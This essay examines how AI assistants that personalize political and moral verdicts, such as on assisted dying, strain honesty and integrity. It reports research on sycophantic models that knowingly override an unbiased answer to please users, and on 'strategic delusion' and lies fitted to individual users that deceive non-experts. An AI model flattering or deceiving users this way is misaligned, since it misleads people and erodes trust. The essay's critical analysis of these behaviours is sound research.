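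Hall wrote the essay in December 2025, a week after the White House budget office issued its purchasing rules. The rules make an exception for judgments that the user has prompted, and Hall reads it as encouraging companies to infer what users want. The text of the rules doesn't go that far. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the exception but doesn't explain how a vendor should tell whether a user has prompted a judgment.

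In Hall's example, someone asks a chatbot whether the law should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors. After reading a summary of both sides, they ask what they personally should think. A model that personalizes without saying so will infer from the user's history that they strongly support trans inclusion, and make the best case against restrictions. The user agrees with all of it, but never learns that some data suggest certain treatments may harm children, or that several European countries have adopted stricter guidelines. Hall accepts that these facts might not change the user's mind, but knowing them would help the user discuss the subject with people who disagree.

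The alternative is to offer users a menu of viewpoints for analysing the question, such as LGBTQ+ rights or conservative social values. Hall admits that choosing is annoying, but says it makes the bias "a tool you pick up, not a filter you can't see". He also considers a model that stays neutral however often the user asks, but thinks this is unlikely to last because users dislike refusals.

Hall distrusts inferring what users want, for two main reasons. People who ask political questions may be ambivalent, angry or testing the model, so a system that guesses what they want to hear will drift towards agreeing with them. What people enjoy in the moment may also differ from what they want on reflection. He and two colleagues showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*).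 Hall writes that Democrats preferred left-wing answers to right-wing ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers most.

In his example, though, the assistant both hides its choice of viewpoint and gives only one side. A user who openly picks the LGBTQ+ rights lens might get an answer that leaves out the same European guidelines. Because she chose the lens, she knows that something may be missing, but not what it is. Hall quotes John Stuart Mill's warning that someone who knows only their own side of a case knows little even of that. This warning supports making people read both sides, but a menu of viewpoints by itself lets them read only one.

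Hall's prototype deals with this by giving every user a neutral answer first. It is a small web app that runs on Google's Gemini. When the user types a political question, the app adds instructions on neutrality, which Hall adapted from the system prompts of Claude, OpenAI's models and Grok. After the neutral answer, the user sees a menu of personas, each with its own instructions and recommended reading list. The nurse would therefore read about the dying person's autonomy before she could ask for the Catholic answer, and the retiree would read about pressure on patients before he could ask for the secular one. A reader commented that they noticed only five perspectives, including libertarian and MAGA, and suggested letting people describe their politics in their own words.

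### A viewpoint setting

Hall also sketches designs for a full-scale chatbot. In one, users pick a viewpoint from a marketplace before they discuss politics. Suppose the nurse selects "Catholic" in March. When she asks about assisted dying in November, the chatbot answers, under a heading that names the viewpoint, that the law should protect patients from pressure.

This is the most explicit choice, but it has practical problems that Hall acknowledges. Most conversations with an assistant aren't political, so asking everyone to choose in advance is cumbersome. The nurse may also forget what she picked or how to change it. By November, she is probably no longer choosing knowingly, unless every reply that the setting affects shows the heading and a button to switch the setting off. The setting can also apply more widely than she intended. She may have had public questions in mind and be surprised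 to find Catholic teaching on duties to parents in the advice about her mother.

Somebody has to write the viewpoints, and Hall suggests that companies could work with political groups, let any group publish its own persona, or base personas on the writings and speeches of well-known politicians. The first suggestion suits assisted dying well. If Catholic bishops wrote the Catholic viewpoint and Humanists UK wrote a secular one, the developer would not have to invent either side's convictions. But it would still decide whom to invite and which viewpoints to list first. If any group could publish a persona, someone would still have to decide how to rank the personas in search results. Slachmuijlder raises the same difficulty about balanced answers in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* (2025), asking who decides which perspectives are legitimate and which are fringe.

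Competing companies could offer the variety instead, with a different outlook in each assistant. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, another Free Systems essay, this could lead to either healthy competition among informed political views or a media system controlled by billionaires.

### A requested role

The nurse can also skip the settings and write "answer as a libertarian would". The assistant might reply that adults own their lives, that the state shouldn't stop a willing doctor from helping, and that no doctor should have to take part. The role lasts for one answer, and she knows what she asked for. In Hall's simplest mock-up, the assistant encourages this kind of request by ending an ordinary reply with an offer of a deeper analysis from a named point of view.

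"As a libertarian, I wonder whether assisted dying should be legal" is an identity cue, while "answer as a libertarian would" is a request. An assistant that treats the first as a request is again guessing which viewpoint the user wants. If the wording is unclear, the assistant can ask whether the user wants an answer from a particular viewpoint.

Some viewpoints have little bearing on some questions. Libertarians disagree with other people about what the state may do, but that hardly helps decide whether a frail woman who has fallen twice should move into a care home. An assistant that gives a libertarian answer anyway will have to make one up.

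Caricature is a more general risk. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), a study of models that imitate social media users, found that the models drifted towards polarized output even after minimal ideological cues. Without examples to copy, most models playing Republicans also matched their assigned leaning less consistently than real Republicans did. The retiree who asks for the Catholic case might therefore get an extreme version that few Catholics would recognise, and think worse of his neighbour. The best safeguard is to show each role, before release, to people who hold the view.

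### Labels on the fitted parts

A third design personalizes the reply but marks which parts it has fitted to the user. In the care home example, the nurse might read that her mother has a 50% chance of another fall this year, marked "same for everyone". Advice to try paid help at home might follow, marked "because you told me in May that families should care for their own".

Google has released something close to this. According to PPC Land, icons in Google's AI search and the Gemini app mark the parts of an answer that drew on the user's own data, and tapping an icon shows the email, photo or search behind that part. OpenAI says ChatGPT lists sources for the reply as a whole, and users can sometimes mark a source as not relevant.

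Labels let people correct bad guesses. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives the example of a man whose photo library contains hundreds of pictures of him at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that he loves golf, when he is only there because his son, whom he loves, plays. Similarly, the retiree may have dozens of photographs from a care home he hates because he visits an aunt there. If the assistant recommends that home because of the photographs, a label will show him why.

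But a label that names a source doesn't show how the source affected the answer. "Based on a past chat" could mean that the assistant remembered the name of the user's mother or that it changed its verdict. An experiment with political chatbots suggests that this extra detail matters. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy, and measured their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after. Support rose by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label, effectively the same. When a card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim, support rose by 6.3 points.

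Nearly everyone already knew that they were talking to an AI, so the plain label gave them no new information. "Personalized for you" could easily become just as uninformative. A useful label would state the direction of the change, such as "your letter to your MP made this answer more favourable to the bill", but few people would want to see that under a verdict on the law. Labels also appear after the answer has been fitted, so the user knows about the fitting without having chosen it. That seems enough for advice on the care home, but this position requires more for assisted dying.

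### Two answers side by side

The retiree could judge the effect for himself if the assistant showed him two answers side by side. One would give both sides of the assisted dying debate, as it would for anyone, and the other would draw on his letter and favour the bill. He would then see a difference that he and the nurse could otherwise discover only by comparing the answers on their phones.

Current products offer personalized and unpersonalized answers separately. Woodward writes that Gemini users can regenerate a reply without personalization, and ChatGPT has an "Unpersonalized" temporary chat, which users must select before starting. In both cases, users must first suspect that personalization is affecting the answers. Another of Hall's mock-ups shows answers side by side, but they come from different political viewpoints, and Hall concedes that people may find several answers at once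 frustrating. It is also sometimes unclear which two viewpoints to show.

In a simpler version, the assistant gives the general answer first and personalizes only as the conversation develops. Cen, who worked on MIT research into chatbots' election answers, recommended this in Fortune (2025), saying there is value in "slowing things down".

An unpersonalized answer isn't necessarily neutral. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers to users with different apparent politics, and found that its answers without any user information were most like those it gave to left-leaning users. A conservative who sees the two columns might take the unpersonalized answer on the left for the plain truth, even though it only shows what the model writes without information about the user.

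### Self-blinding

To show what it would have told a stranger, the assistant needs to answer without being influenced by what it knows about the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) shows that instructing a model to ignore such information works badly. It proposes *self-blinding*, in which the model sends the question, without the biasing details, to a fresh copy of itself and reads the copy's answer.

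They first tested two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1, on 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender and kept the rest of the text the same. The measure was the log-odds of a yes,

$$r = \ln\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{no})}$$

and they compared *r* when the model knew the person's race and gender with *r* when it had never seen them. The table gives the average size of the gap, so zero would mean that the model answered exactly as if blind.

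| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A gap of 1.34 changes the odds of a yes by a factor of nearly four. The instructions partly reduced the average bias for or against particular groups, but each one moved individual answers further from the blind ones. When the researchers gave each model the answer of a properly blinded copy, the model mostly followed that answer. The gap fell below its starting level, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

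The second test is closer to the retiree's case. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes over matters such as dirty dishes and inheritances, and always included both people's accounts in full. They changed only the order of the accounts and which one the user called "my side". Calling an account "my side" raised support for it by 16.1 log-odds units in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user instead.

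For the blinded copies, the researchers replaced "me" and "them" with random letters. GPT-4.1 then followed its blinded copy's answer 83% of the time when that answer favored the user and 76% when it didn't. Some sycophancy remained, though much less than under any instruction. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they had the unbiased answer and overrode it.

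These were one-word answers from older models, and none of the questions was political. The models also consulted a copy of themselves in at most 35% of cases, even when told to ignore race and gender or to imagine not knowing them. GPT-4.1's messages to its copy often revealed the person's gender with a pronoun. So a developer would do better to build the blinding into the product than to leave it to the model.

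When the nurse asks about assisted dying, the software could remove her faith, opinion and history from the question and send the rest to a fresh copy of the model. That copy returns a verdict, such as "yes, with strict safeguards", and its main reasons. A second copy, which knows her, then explains the verdict using examples from a hospice ward. Because models sometimes override their blinded copies, the software should insert the verdict itself and let the second copy write only the explanation. A third copy that knows nothing about her could check that the explanation doesn't undermine the verdict by reading it and reporting which answer it seems to support.

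Blinding also combines well with open choice. If the nurse selects the Catholic viewpoint, the software can pass on that selection and nothing else about her. The retiree would read the same verdict if he selected that viewpoint out of curiosity.

The difficult step is deciding what to remove. If the nurse writes "as a Catholic, I've watched patients withdraw their request once their pain relief worked", the first three words should go, but the observation is evidence and should stay. In the care home question, the user's values are part of what she is asking about, so a fully blinded copy would give advice that doesn't fit her. The developer could instead blind only the estimate of her mother's risk, so that the assistant can't exaggerate the figure for users who tend to dismiss danger, because it doesn't know who they are.

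### Choosing to hear agreement

Many people who can choose a chatbot's viewpoint will pick the one they already hold. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 US adults choose between two fact-checking chatbots, one that drew on outlets such as The Guardian and Mother Jones and one that drew on outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart. Most liberals (88.8%) chose the left-leaning bot, and most conservatives (64.2%) chose the right-leaning one. Other research finds that people like chatbots that agree with them. Hall himself asked in his interview with Harrison whether it is good for the AI you choose for its values to tell you only what you already believe.

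The same experiment is somewhat reassuring about facts. When the chosen bot correctly confirmed a true headline, users' trust in the headline rose by 1.09 points on a five-point scale, and when it correctly rejected a false headline, their trust in that headline fell by 0.85. In a companion study where everyone used both bots, corrections mostly worked whichever side the bot was on. However, the researchers had told both bots to cite fact-checking organisations where possible, and both were right at least 80% of the time. When a chosen bot wrongly rejected a true headline, trust in the headline fell by 1.02 points. Letting users choose a viewpoint is therefore much safer if all the bots have to work from the same facts.

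Defenders can add that adults are entitled to one-sided reading, and that the nurse who always picks the Catholic answer at least knows that she does. This is a good defense of her choice, but it does less to address the public's interest in having voters who have encountered the other side's arguments. Hall's fixed order, which puts the neutral answer first, addresses much of that concern, though it requires a little scrolling.

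### When nobody opens the menu

A menu of viewpoints has no effect on users who ignore it. Hall says it is unclear how often users would accept an invitation to read another viewpoint, and that the design won't solve the problem if they rarely do. If 95 users in 100 read only the first answer, the developer's policy for that answer matters far more than the menu.

Open choice therefore needs a default, which has to come from another position. The default could be one verdict for everybody or a balanced account without a verdict, but either can lean politically. Harrison reports that on 18 of Hall's 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, although an instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less biased and more trustworthy. The developer could instead require users to choose a viewpoint the first time they ask about politics,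 but many would pick any option just to dismiss the question.

A menu of viewpoints makes it easier to defend withholding a verdict by default. Critics object that some people want a verdict, but a menu lets those people get one with a click, and users who never click have still read both sides.

### The assistant's own voice

After reading the Catholic case, the nurse may ask, "And do you agree with that?" Her choice of viewpoint settled what the assistant would argue, but not how it should answer her now. An assistant that argues for a viewpoint on request is performing, as a barrister does, and Anthropic's honesty rules treat such a performance differently from a sincere assertion.

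Tailoring could return if the assistant steps out of the role and tells the nurse that it does agree, and tells the retiree that it agrees with the humanists. The open choice would then be hiding flattery. Users can also shift the views the assistant expresses within the role. Fu and colleagues found that a persona changes a model's starting position but barely changes how far users then move it.

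Defenders can reply that the menu was never meant to settle this, and that whatever the assistant says in its own voice should be the same for both users. It might decline to give either one a verdict, or give both the blinded verdict. That seems right, but then open choice supplements stance invariance rather than replacing it. The assistant also needs to keep its own voice distinct from the chosen viewpoint over time. After a month of advice under the Catholic heading, the nurse may stop noticing the heading and start to think of the assistant as a Catholic friend.

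### Viewpoints that somebody else chose

Suppose the retiree asks about his mother on the website of a company that runs care homes. The company has instructed the assistant to recommend moving to a care home whenever a parent has fallen. He wasn't offered a choice of viewpoints, so he assumes the advice is impartial. OpenAI's rules allow something similar in politics, where a business can have the model oppose affirmative action without the user knowing.

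If users should get different opinions only when they knowingly choose them, this breaks the rule, even though the assistant treats all the company's visitors alike. The natural remedy is to show people the instruction. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the card that quoted the instructions roughly halved the chatbot's effect, which suggests that this helps. But each participant had only one conversation, so the card may work less well on people who see it every day.

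Businesses have little incentive to volunteer such a card, because the people who saw it also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. EU law requires less disclosure than the card provides. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, but that kind of label made no difference in the experiment. EU rules on political advertising require the sponsor's name, but they don't cover chatbots.

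Under Vought's memo, US federal agencies can ask a vendor that resells another company's model to disclose the system prompts, fine-tuning and filters it has added. The retiree has no such right, and a list of filters would be of little use to him. He needs a one-sentence notice above the advice, stating who runs the assistant and that it has been instructed to recommend a move. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that such a notice is reliable only if the company that writes it is honest, and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

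## Does honesty forbid telling different people different things?

Suppose an MP tells a parish meeting on Monday that assisted dying would endanger frail old people and the ban must stay, then tells a humanist dinner on Thursday that the ban is cruel and must go. Most people would call her dishonest without asking which speech was right, so she can't be dishonest because she is wrong about assisted dying. If she is dishonest for some other reason, such as misreporting what she thinks, an assistant that tells the nurse no and the retiree yes may be dishonest in the same way, even if the question has no correct answer.

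### Lying, misleading, insincerity and bullshit

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying is making a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending that person to believe it. Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the man is somewhere else, but by chance the comrade is there and the guards catch him.

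People can therefore lie about matters of taste. In another of the entry's examples, Teresa tries on a new dress and asks her husband Jacobo whether it looks good. He says yes, though he thinks it's ugly. Even if there is no fact about whether the dress is ugly, Jacobo has misreported what he thinks of it.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defined a liar as someone who states something they believe to be false and wants the hearer to think they believe it. This fits the MP better than the standard definition, because she may not care whether the parish goes on opposing assisted dying, as long as it thinks she opposes it.

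Under both definitions, someone who thinks that moral claims are neither true nor false can't lie by saying "the ban is cruel", because she can't believe that it is false. Some philosophers close this gap by counting it as a lie to assert something you don't believe to be true. The problem doesn't arise if the MP says "I think the ban is cruel", because that is a claim about her own mind, which she can believe to be false.

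A person can mislead others by saying only true things. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true but suggests she hasn't seen him, when in fact she went on a date with him last night. The MP could mislead in the same way by telling the parish about hospice doctors who fear the bill, and the humanists about a dying constituent who begged for it. Both stories might be true, but each audience would think the MP was on its side.

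Insincerity is broader than lying. The philosopher David Simpson, whose account the encyclopedia summarizes, calls a lie an insincere assertion because the belief that should accompany it is missing. People are also insincere when they apologize without regret or congratulate rivals without pleasure. Similarly, an assistant that praises every question may be insincere without asserting anything about the world.

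In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Unlike a liar, who must think he knows the truth before he can lead people away from it, the bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose and may be right by accident. He hides his indifference by passing for someone who is trying to get things right. Frankfurt's example of humbug, a close relative, is a Fourth of July orator who talks about the divine guidance of the Founding Fathers. The orator wants the crowd to think of him as a patriot, and isn't trying to deceive anyone about American history. The MP may be much like him. If she has never worked out what she thinks about assisted dying and says whatever gets applause, she has no belief to contradict, so she hasn't lied to either audience in the usual sense.

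| Fault | What the speaker does | What the speaker misrepresents |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | States something they believe to be false, wanting the hearer to accept it or to think they believe it | Their own belief, and usually the subject too |
| Misleading | Leads the hearer to a false conclusion, often by saying something true | Whatever the hearer wrongly concludes, which may be where the speaker stands |
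| Insincerity | Expresses a belief, feeling or intention they don't have | Their own state of mind |
| Bullshit | Speaks without caring about the truth while seeming to care | What they are trying to do |

A speaker can lie, be insincere or mislead even if "Should assisted dying be legal?" has no correct answer. Lying and insincerity only require the speaker to misreport a state of mind, and misleading only requires that the hearer can be wrong about something, such as how the MP will vote. So the lack of a correct answer doesn't excuse telling two audiences opposite things.

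Frankfurt would be suspicious of this move from facts about the world to facts about the speaker. He ends his essay by attacking people who give up on describing reality and try to be true to themselves instead. He argues that facts about ourselves are no more solid than other facts, and often less so, and that to that extent "sincerity itself is bullshit". His target is someone who doubts that we can know how anything really is, but a person can doubt that there is a fact about what the law should be and still accept that there is a fact about how an MP intends to vote. Frankfurt is right, though, that people often say "I believe" about subjects on which they have no settled belief, which creates the impression that they have one.

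### Sincerity and accuracy

In his last published book, Williams tries to show why truth is valuable rather than explain what it is, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truth and Truthfulness*. He concentrates on two virtues, which he calls Sincerity and Accuracy. Levine's *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities* explains Sincerity as sharing what one believes with other people, and Accuracy as making the effort to find out what is true, as opposed to what one wishes or has been told. Each is worth little without the other, because a sincere person may share childish fantasies and an accurate one may keep everything she learns to herself.

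Now suppose the MP is impressionable. She sincerely comes to oppose the bill after the parishioners move her on Monday, then to support it after the humanists move her just as much on Thursday. She tells no lies and cares about what she says. She fails at Accuracy because she lets her company decide what she believes, when evidence and reflection should. She is also inaccurate about herself. If she has changed her mind with every audience for a year, she ought to know that her convictions don't last, so it is careless of her to say "I am firmly convinced" even when she feels it.

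An assistant might be more like the impressionable MP than the lying one. If its beliefs changed with each user, its developer could truthfully say that it never contradicts its own beliefs.

### Integrity before other people

People usually call the MP two-faced, which is a criticism of her integrity at least as much as of her honesty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on integrity, some accounts treat it mainly as a relation a person has to herself, and others mainly as a matter of acting morally. Cheshire Calhoun's article "Standing for Something", as summarized in a review by Weithman (1995), rejects three familiar pictures of integrity: a unified self, loyalty to the commitments that make one who one is, and keeping one's hands clean. Calhoun objects that each reduces integrity to something else and makes it a private affair.

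In her own account, people of integrity act as members of a community trying to work out together what it is best to do. They stand by their best judgement because it matters to the others who are trying to decide. They also have to take the others' opinions seriously, or they are merely stubborn.

This explains what is wrong with the impressionable MP, and with the one who misleads by telling only true stories. MPs voted on assisted dying by conscience, so the public had a particular interest in what each had concluded. An MP who repeats each audience's opinion back to it keeps her own out of the discussion. The parishioners don't learn that someone who has read the evidence disagrees with them, so she doesn't hear their objections.

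A two-faced speaker therefore always lacks integrity in Calhoun's sense, and she is also dishonest whenever she misreports her view or lets people misunderstand it. An MP who announced "I say whatever my audience wants to hear" would lack integrity without being dishonest.

Weithman raises several difficulties for Calhoun's account, two of which matter for an assistant. Calhoun's examples of integrity include Galileo and Luther, whose judgements still matter centuries later. Most people would have to deceive themselves about their importance to act as if their own judgements mattered that much. This is less of a problem for a program that talks to hundreds of millions of people, since its judgements affect others whether or not it acts as if they do. But the program won't live under the law on assisted dying and has no vote, so it is at most an odd member of the community that decides. Calhoun's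 account gives it much more reason to be consistent when it offers a judgement than to offer one at all.

Weithman also argues that standing by a judgement is a virtue only if the judgement is true. A conscientious Nazi who sticks to his belief in German superiority, for example, isn't showing integrity. If Weithman is right, integrity, unlike honesty, requires a correct answer, and nobody could show integrity on a question that has none. A defender of Calhoun could reply that the Nazi's judgement is indefensible as well as false, and that on questions where careful people disagree, judging carefully is enough. That seems the better view, since otherwise nobody could tell which MPs in such a close vote had acted with integrity.

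### What the audience understands

Some people say opposite things to different audiences as part of their job, and few call them liars. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan offer an explanation, described in the encyclopedia's entry on lying. They hold that a speaker asserts something only if she thinks the circumstances justify her hearer in believing that she accepts it. So when everyone knows she isn't giving her own view, she isn't asserting what she says.

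The MP has no such excuse. Her audiences believe she is telling them what she thinks and how she will vote, and some people came to hear that. She could have honestly presented a policy she privately disliked by saying "the party's position is", but she would have had to present the same policy on both evenings.

A barrister may argue in one trial that a witness's memory is reliable and in another that memories like that are worthless. The judge and jury know that her job is to make the best case for her side, so they don't expect to learn her private opinion. Tebben's *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm* discusses a similar case, an advertising copywriter who writes that a toothpaste will freshen your breath. The toothpaste company makes that claim, not the copywriter. But a barrister may not knowingly mislead the court about the facts. And if her client asks in private whether he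 will win, he wants her real opinion, so repeating her optimistic courtroom speech would deceive him.

Diplomats often rely on a shared code. The encyclopedia's example is a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home". If both know that this means she doesn't want to see him, the servant has told him something true. When an ambassador calls a furious meeting "frank", other ambassadors understand her, but a newspaper reader who doesn't know the code may think the meeting went well. If she told one government that her country would sign a treaty and another that it would not, a shared code would not make her honest, because each would rely on what she said and at least one would be wrong about her country's intentions.

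The teacher is the hardest of these cases, because she does seem to be making an assertion. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, uses such cases to argue against the view that people may assert only what they know, which normally implies that they believe it. Stella, a devout Christian who teaches nine-year-olds, has believed in creationism since childhood. She recognizes that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution, and she thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. So she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she doesn't believe. Lackey calls this a *selfless assertion* and holds that Stella has done nothing wrong. Lackey proposes instead that a claim need only be reasonable for the speaker to believe, and that she must assert it at least partly for that reason.

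Some philosophers reply that Stella is speaking for her school or for science teachers in general, as the copywriter speaks for the toothpaste company. Tebben answers with the case of Bruno, who speaks only for himself. Bruno's depression makes him believe that his life will be miserable, but he knows that the illness produced this belief. Trying earnestly to tell his wife the truth, he says he has a happy future ahead of him.

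John Turri tested stories like Stella's on ordinary readers. They approved of the assertions but mostly said that the characters believed them, even after reading that they didn't. Tebben thinks this is irrelevant to Lackey's argument, since Lackey stipulates that Stella doesn't believe what she says. But it is relevant to honesty, because if readers assume that speakers believe their assertions even when told otherwise, Stella's pupils will surely assume it too, and will be wrong about her. This does little harm, since they came to learn about human origins, not about Stella. But if a pupil asked whether she believed it herself, answering yes would be a lie.

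When reporting facts, an assistant can do as Stella does and properly tell both the nurse and the retiree what the evidence suggests about pressure from relatives, whatever it does or doesn't believe. Her example doesn't extend to verdicts on the law. She could set her own belief aside because the evidence supported one answer, but no body of evidence on assisted dying supports a single verdict.

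What an assistant may say about the law therefore depends mostly on what its users think it is doing. If the nurse has selected a Catholic viewpoint, the assistant is speaking as the barrister does. If she has only asked a question and reads "No, the law should protect patients from pressure", she will take this as a judgement about the law that anyone might have received, which puts her in the same position as the parishioners. Labels would remove much of the objection from publicity for the same reason.

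### Does a language model have a view to report?

All of these people have minds, but it is unclear whether a language model has one in the sense that matters. Philosophers disagree about whether these programs make assertions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) takes seriously the argument that assertion requires beliefs and intentions, which language models may lack. Their output would then be only "quasi-assertion". But the paper notes that such arguments don't by themselves show that quasi-assertion is a worse way to pass on knowledge. It asks why an airport announcement should be an assertion when it comes from an employee but not when the same words come from a computer over the same loudspeaker.

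The comparison works well for gate changes. A passenger can rely on the computer's announcements because the airport takes responsibility for them. With assisted dying, there may be nobody who takes responsibility for what the model says, because a developer can disclaim its model's opinions, as OpenAI did in its 2025 rules. If the model has no view either, the retiree has read an opinion that nobody holds.

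Philosophers have long used one type of sentence to show that asserting something means vouching for one's own belief in it. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly say it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on 200 such sentences, which philosophers call Moorean after G. E. Moore. Most models ranked them as people do, below an ordinary sentence and above a contradiction. The oddness should disappear when the speaker isn't asserting the first part of the sentence, and the models' responses reflected this. Models with reasoning switched on accepted "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" 53 percentage points more often when a pupil was reading the first part from a worksheet than when she asserted it herself. For an ordinary sentence, the difference was 6 points.

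The researchers then asked the models what a speaker could say in various situations, and separately what situation a speaker might be in, given what she had said. When her evidence showed one thing and she believed the opposite, the models had her assert the belief, which implies that Stella should have taught creationism. But when the models interpreted a Moorean sentence, they attributed it to speakers who, according to their earlier answers, would never have said it. Their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling the paradox and applying a rule. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. The tests concerned Robin's beliefs, not the models' own, but they show that a model can learn what "I think" commits people to without being guided by that commitment.

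Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid the question of what belief really is and ask whether attributing beliefs to a model helps predict what it will do. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tried to explain all 16 with a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's inferred degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision *j*, they fitted

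$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z)$$

where *a_j* = 1 means that the model chose yes. For the most capable models, a *z* inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well. It ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

The equation has the same form as the one behind the Pander Score, with the model's inferred belief in place of the user's attitude. A sincere model's answers should depend on its own belief and not on the user's attitude. On questions of fact, it seems reasonable to say that the best models have something like beliefs. Smolin and Wilder didn't test values, but a researcher could ask a model to vote on assisted dying, mark essays for and against it, choose which of two campaigns should get a donation and advise an undecided MP, and then see whether a single number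 predicts all the answers.

### What "I think" commits a model to

Such a test could have three outcomes. The first is that the model has a stable view, meaning the same number predicts its answers whether a Catholic or a humanist is asking. In that case, "I think the law should change, with strict safeguards" accurately reports the model's view. Giving the nurse the opposite verdict or claiming to have no opinion would be insincere in the ordinary sense, but declining to answer would not.

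It might instead have only an unstable tendency. If a tester asks the question in 100 neutral wordings, the model might say yes to 60 of them. It might say yes to 85 after the retiree's introduction and 30 after the nurse's. When it tells the retiree "I think the law should change", it describes its answer in that conversation fairly well. But he will hear a settled opinion, and expect the same answer if he rewords the question or a neighbour asks it. A more honest reply would be "I lean towards yes, but not firmly, and how people put the question affects my answer."

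A model that sounds firm may still have only a tendency. *AssertBench* (2025) tested whether models kept to their own assessment of a factual statement when a user framed it differently. Most kept to it more often on facts they had misjudged under a neutral wording than on facts they had judged correctly. The test used models from early 2025, but even for newer models, holding out against a user doesn't show that the model has good grounds for its answer. Frankfurt's warning about self-knowledge also applies. Nothing guarantees that a model can observe its own tendencies, so its description of them should come from tests its developer has run.

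Finally, the model might have no view, in which case no number predicts its answers and each verdict is only a plausible continuation of the conversation. "I think" would then be neither sincere nor insincere, but it would still mislead users, who would assume it expressed an opinion. Whether the verdict would count as bullshit depends on the definition. Frankfurt's bullshitter conceals what he is up to, which a program without aims cannot do. According to Prospect, the philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Frankfurt that what matters is the product, not the process that made it. By that definition, a machine can produce bullshit without being a bullshitter. A model with no view should drop "I think" and offer what it can support, such as the best argument on each side and the facts those arguments depend on.

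A model can't honestly give two users opposite verdicts as its own general opinion in any of these cases. The best defence of doing so is that the nurse and the retiree are talking to different speakers. Smolin and Wilder suggest that a model's beliefs might be held by the underlying model, a persona it adopts, or a single *instance*, meaning the model together with one conversation so far. They found that a model's inferred beliefs changed meaningfully as it reasoned about a case, so two instances can differ. A defender of tailoring could say that the nurse's instance sincerely opposes assisted dying and the retiree's sincerely supports it, just as two doctors at the same practice may disagree.

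Two doctors who disagree, though, have usually reached their views separately, and a patient can see that they are two people. The assistant's instances give different opinions because one user mentioned a chapel and the other a letter to his MP. Both users also think they are consulting the same adviser, with one name and one reputation. If the assistant uses "I" to mean only "this conversation", it has to say so. Once it does, it is like the impressionable MP, who is sincere with every audience but not much use to anyone who wants to know what a careful observer would conclude.

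### Truthfulness in place of sincerity

Well before these experiments, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, proposed a standard that doesn't depend on what a model believes. They call a system *honest* if it states only what it believes, and *truthful* if it states only what is true:

$$\text{Honest:}\quad \forall S\,\big(\mathrm{states}(S) \Rightarrow \mathrm{believes}(S)\big)$$

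$$\text{Truthful:}\quad \forall S\,\big(\mathrm{states}(S) \Rightarrow \mathrm{true}(S)\big)$$

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard, partly because outsiders can check whether a statement is true without determining what a machine believes. They also see a loophole in an honesty rule. If developers reward a system for saying something false and also require it to be honest, it can meet both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this *strategic delusion*. An assistant that earned approval by agreeing with people, and whose "beliefs" shifted to match each user's, would be an example whenever the user was wrong.

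No system can be right every time, so they propose that AI systems avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that an AI system of the day should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. They also redefine lying so that it doesn't require intention. An AI lie is a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no regard for truth. To identify one, they suggest imagining slightly different circumstances. A false statement is a lie if it would change with what benefits the speaker but hardly change with the facts. They are particularly worried about lies fitted to individuals, because a system could tell the truth to the experts who might expose it and deceive everyone else.

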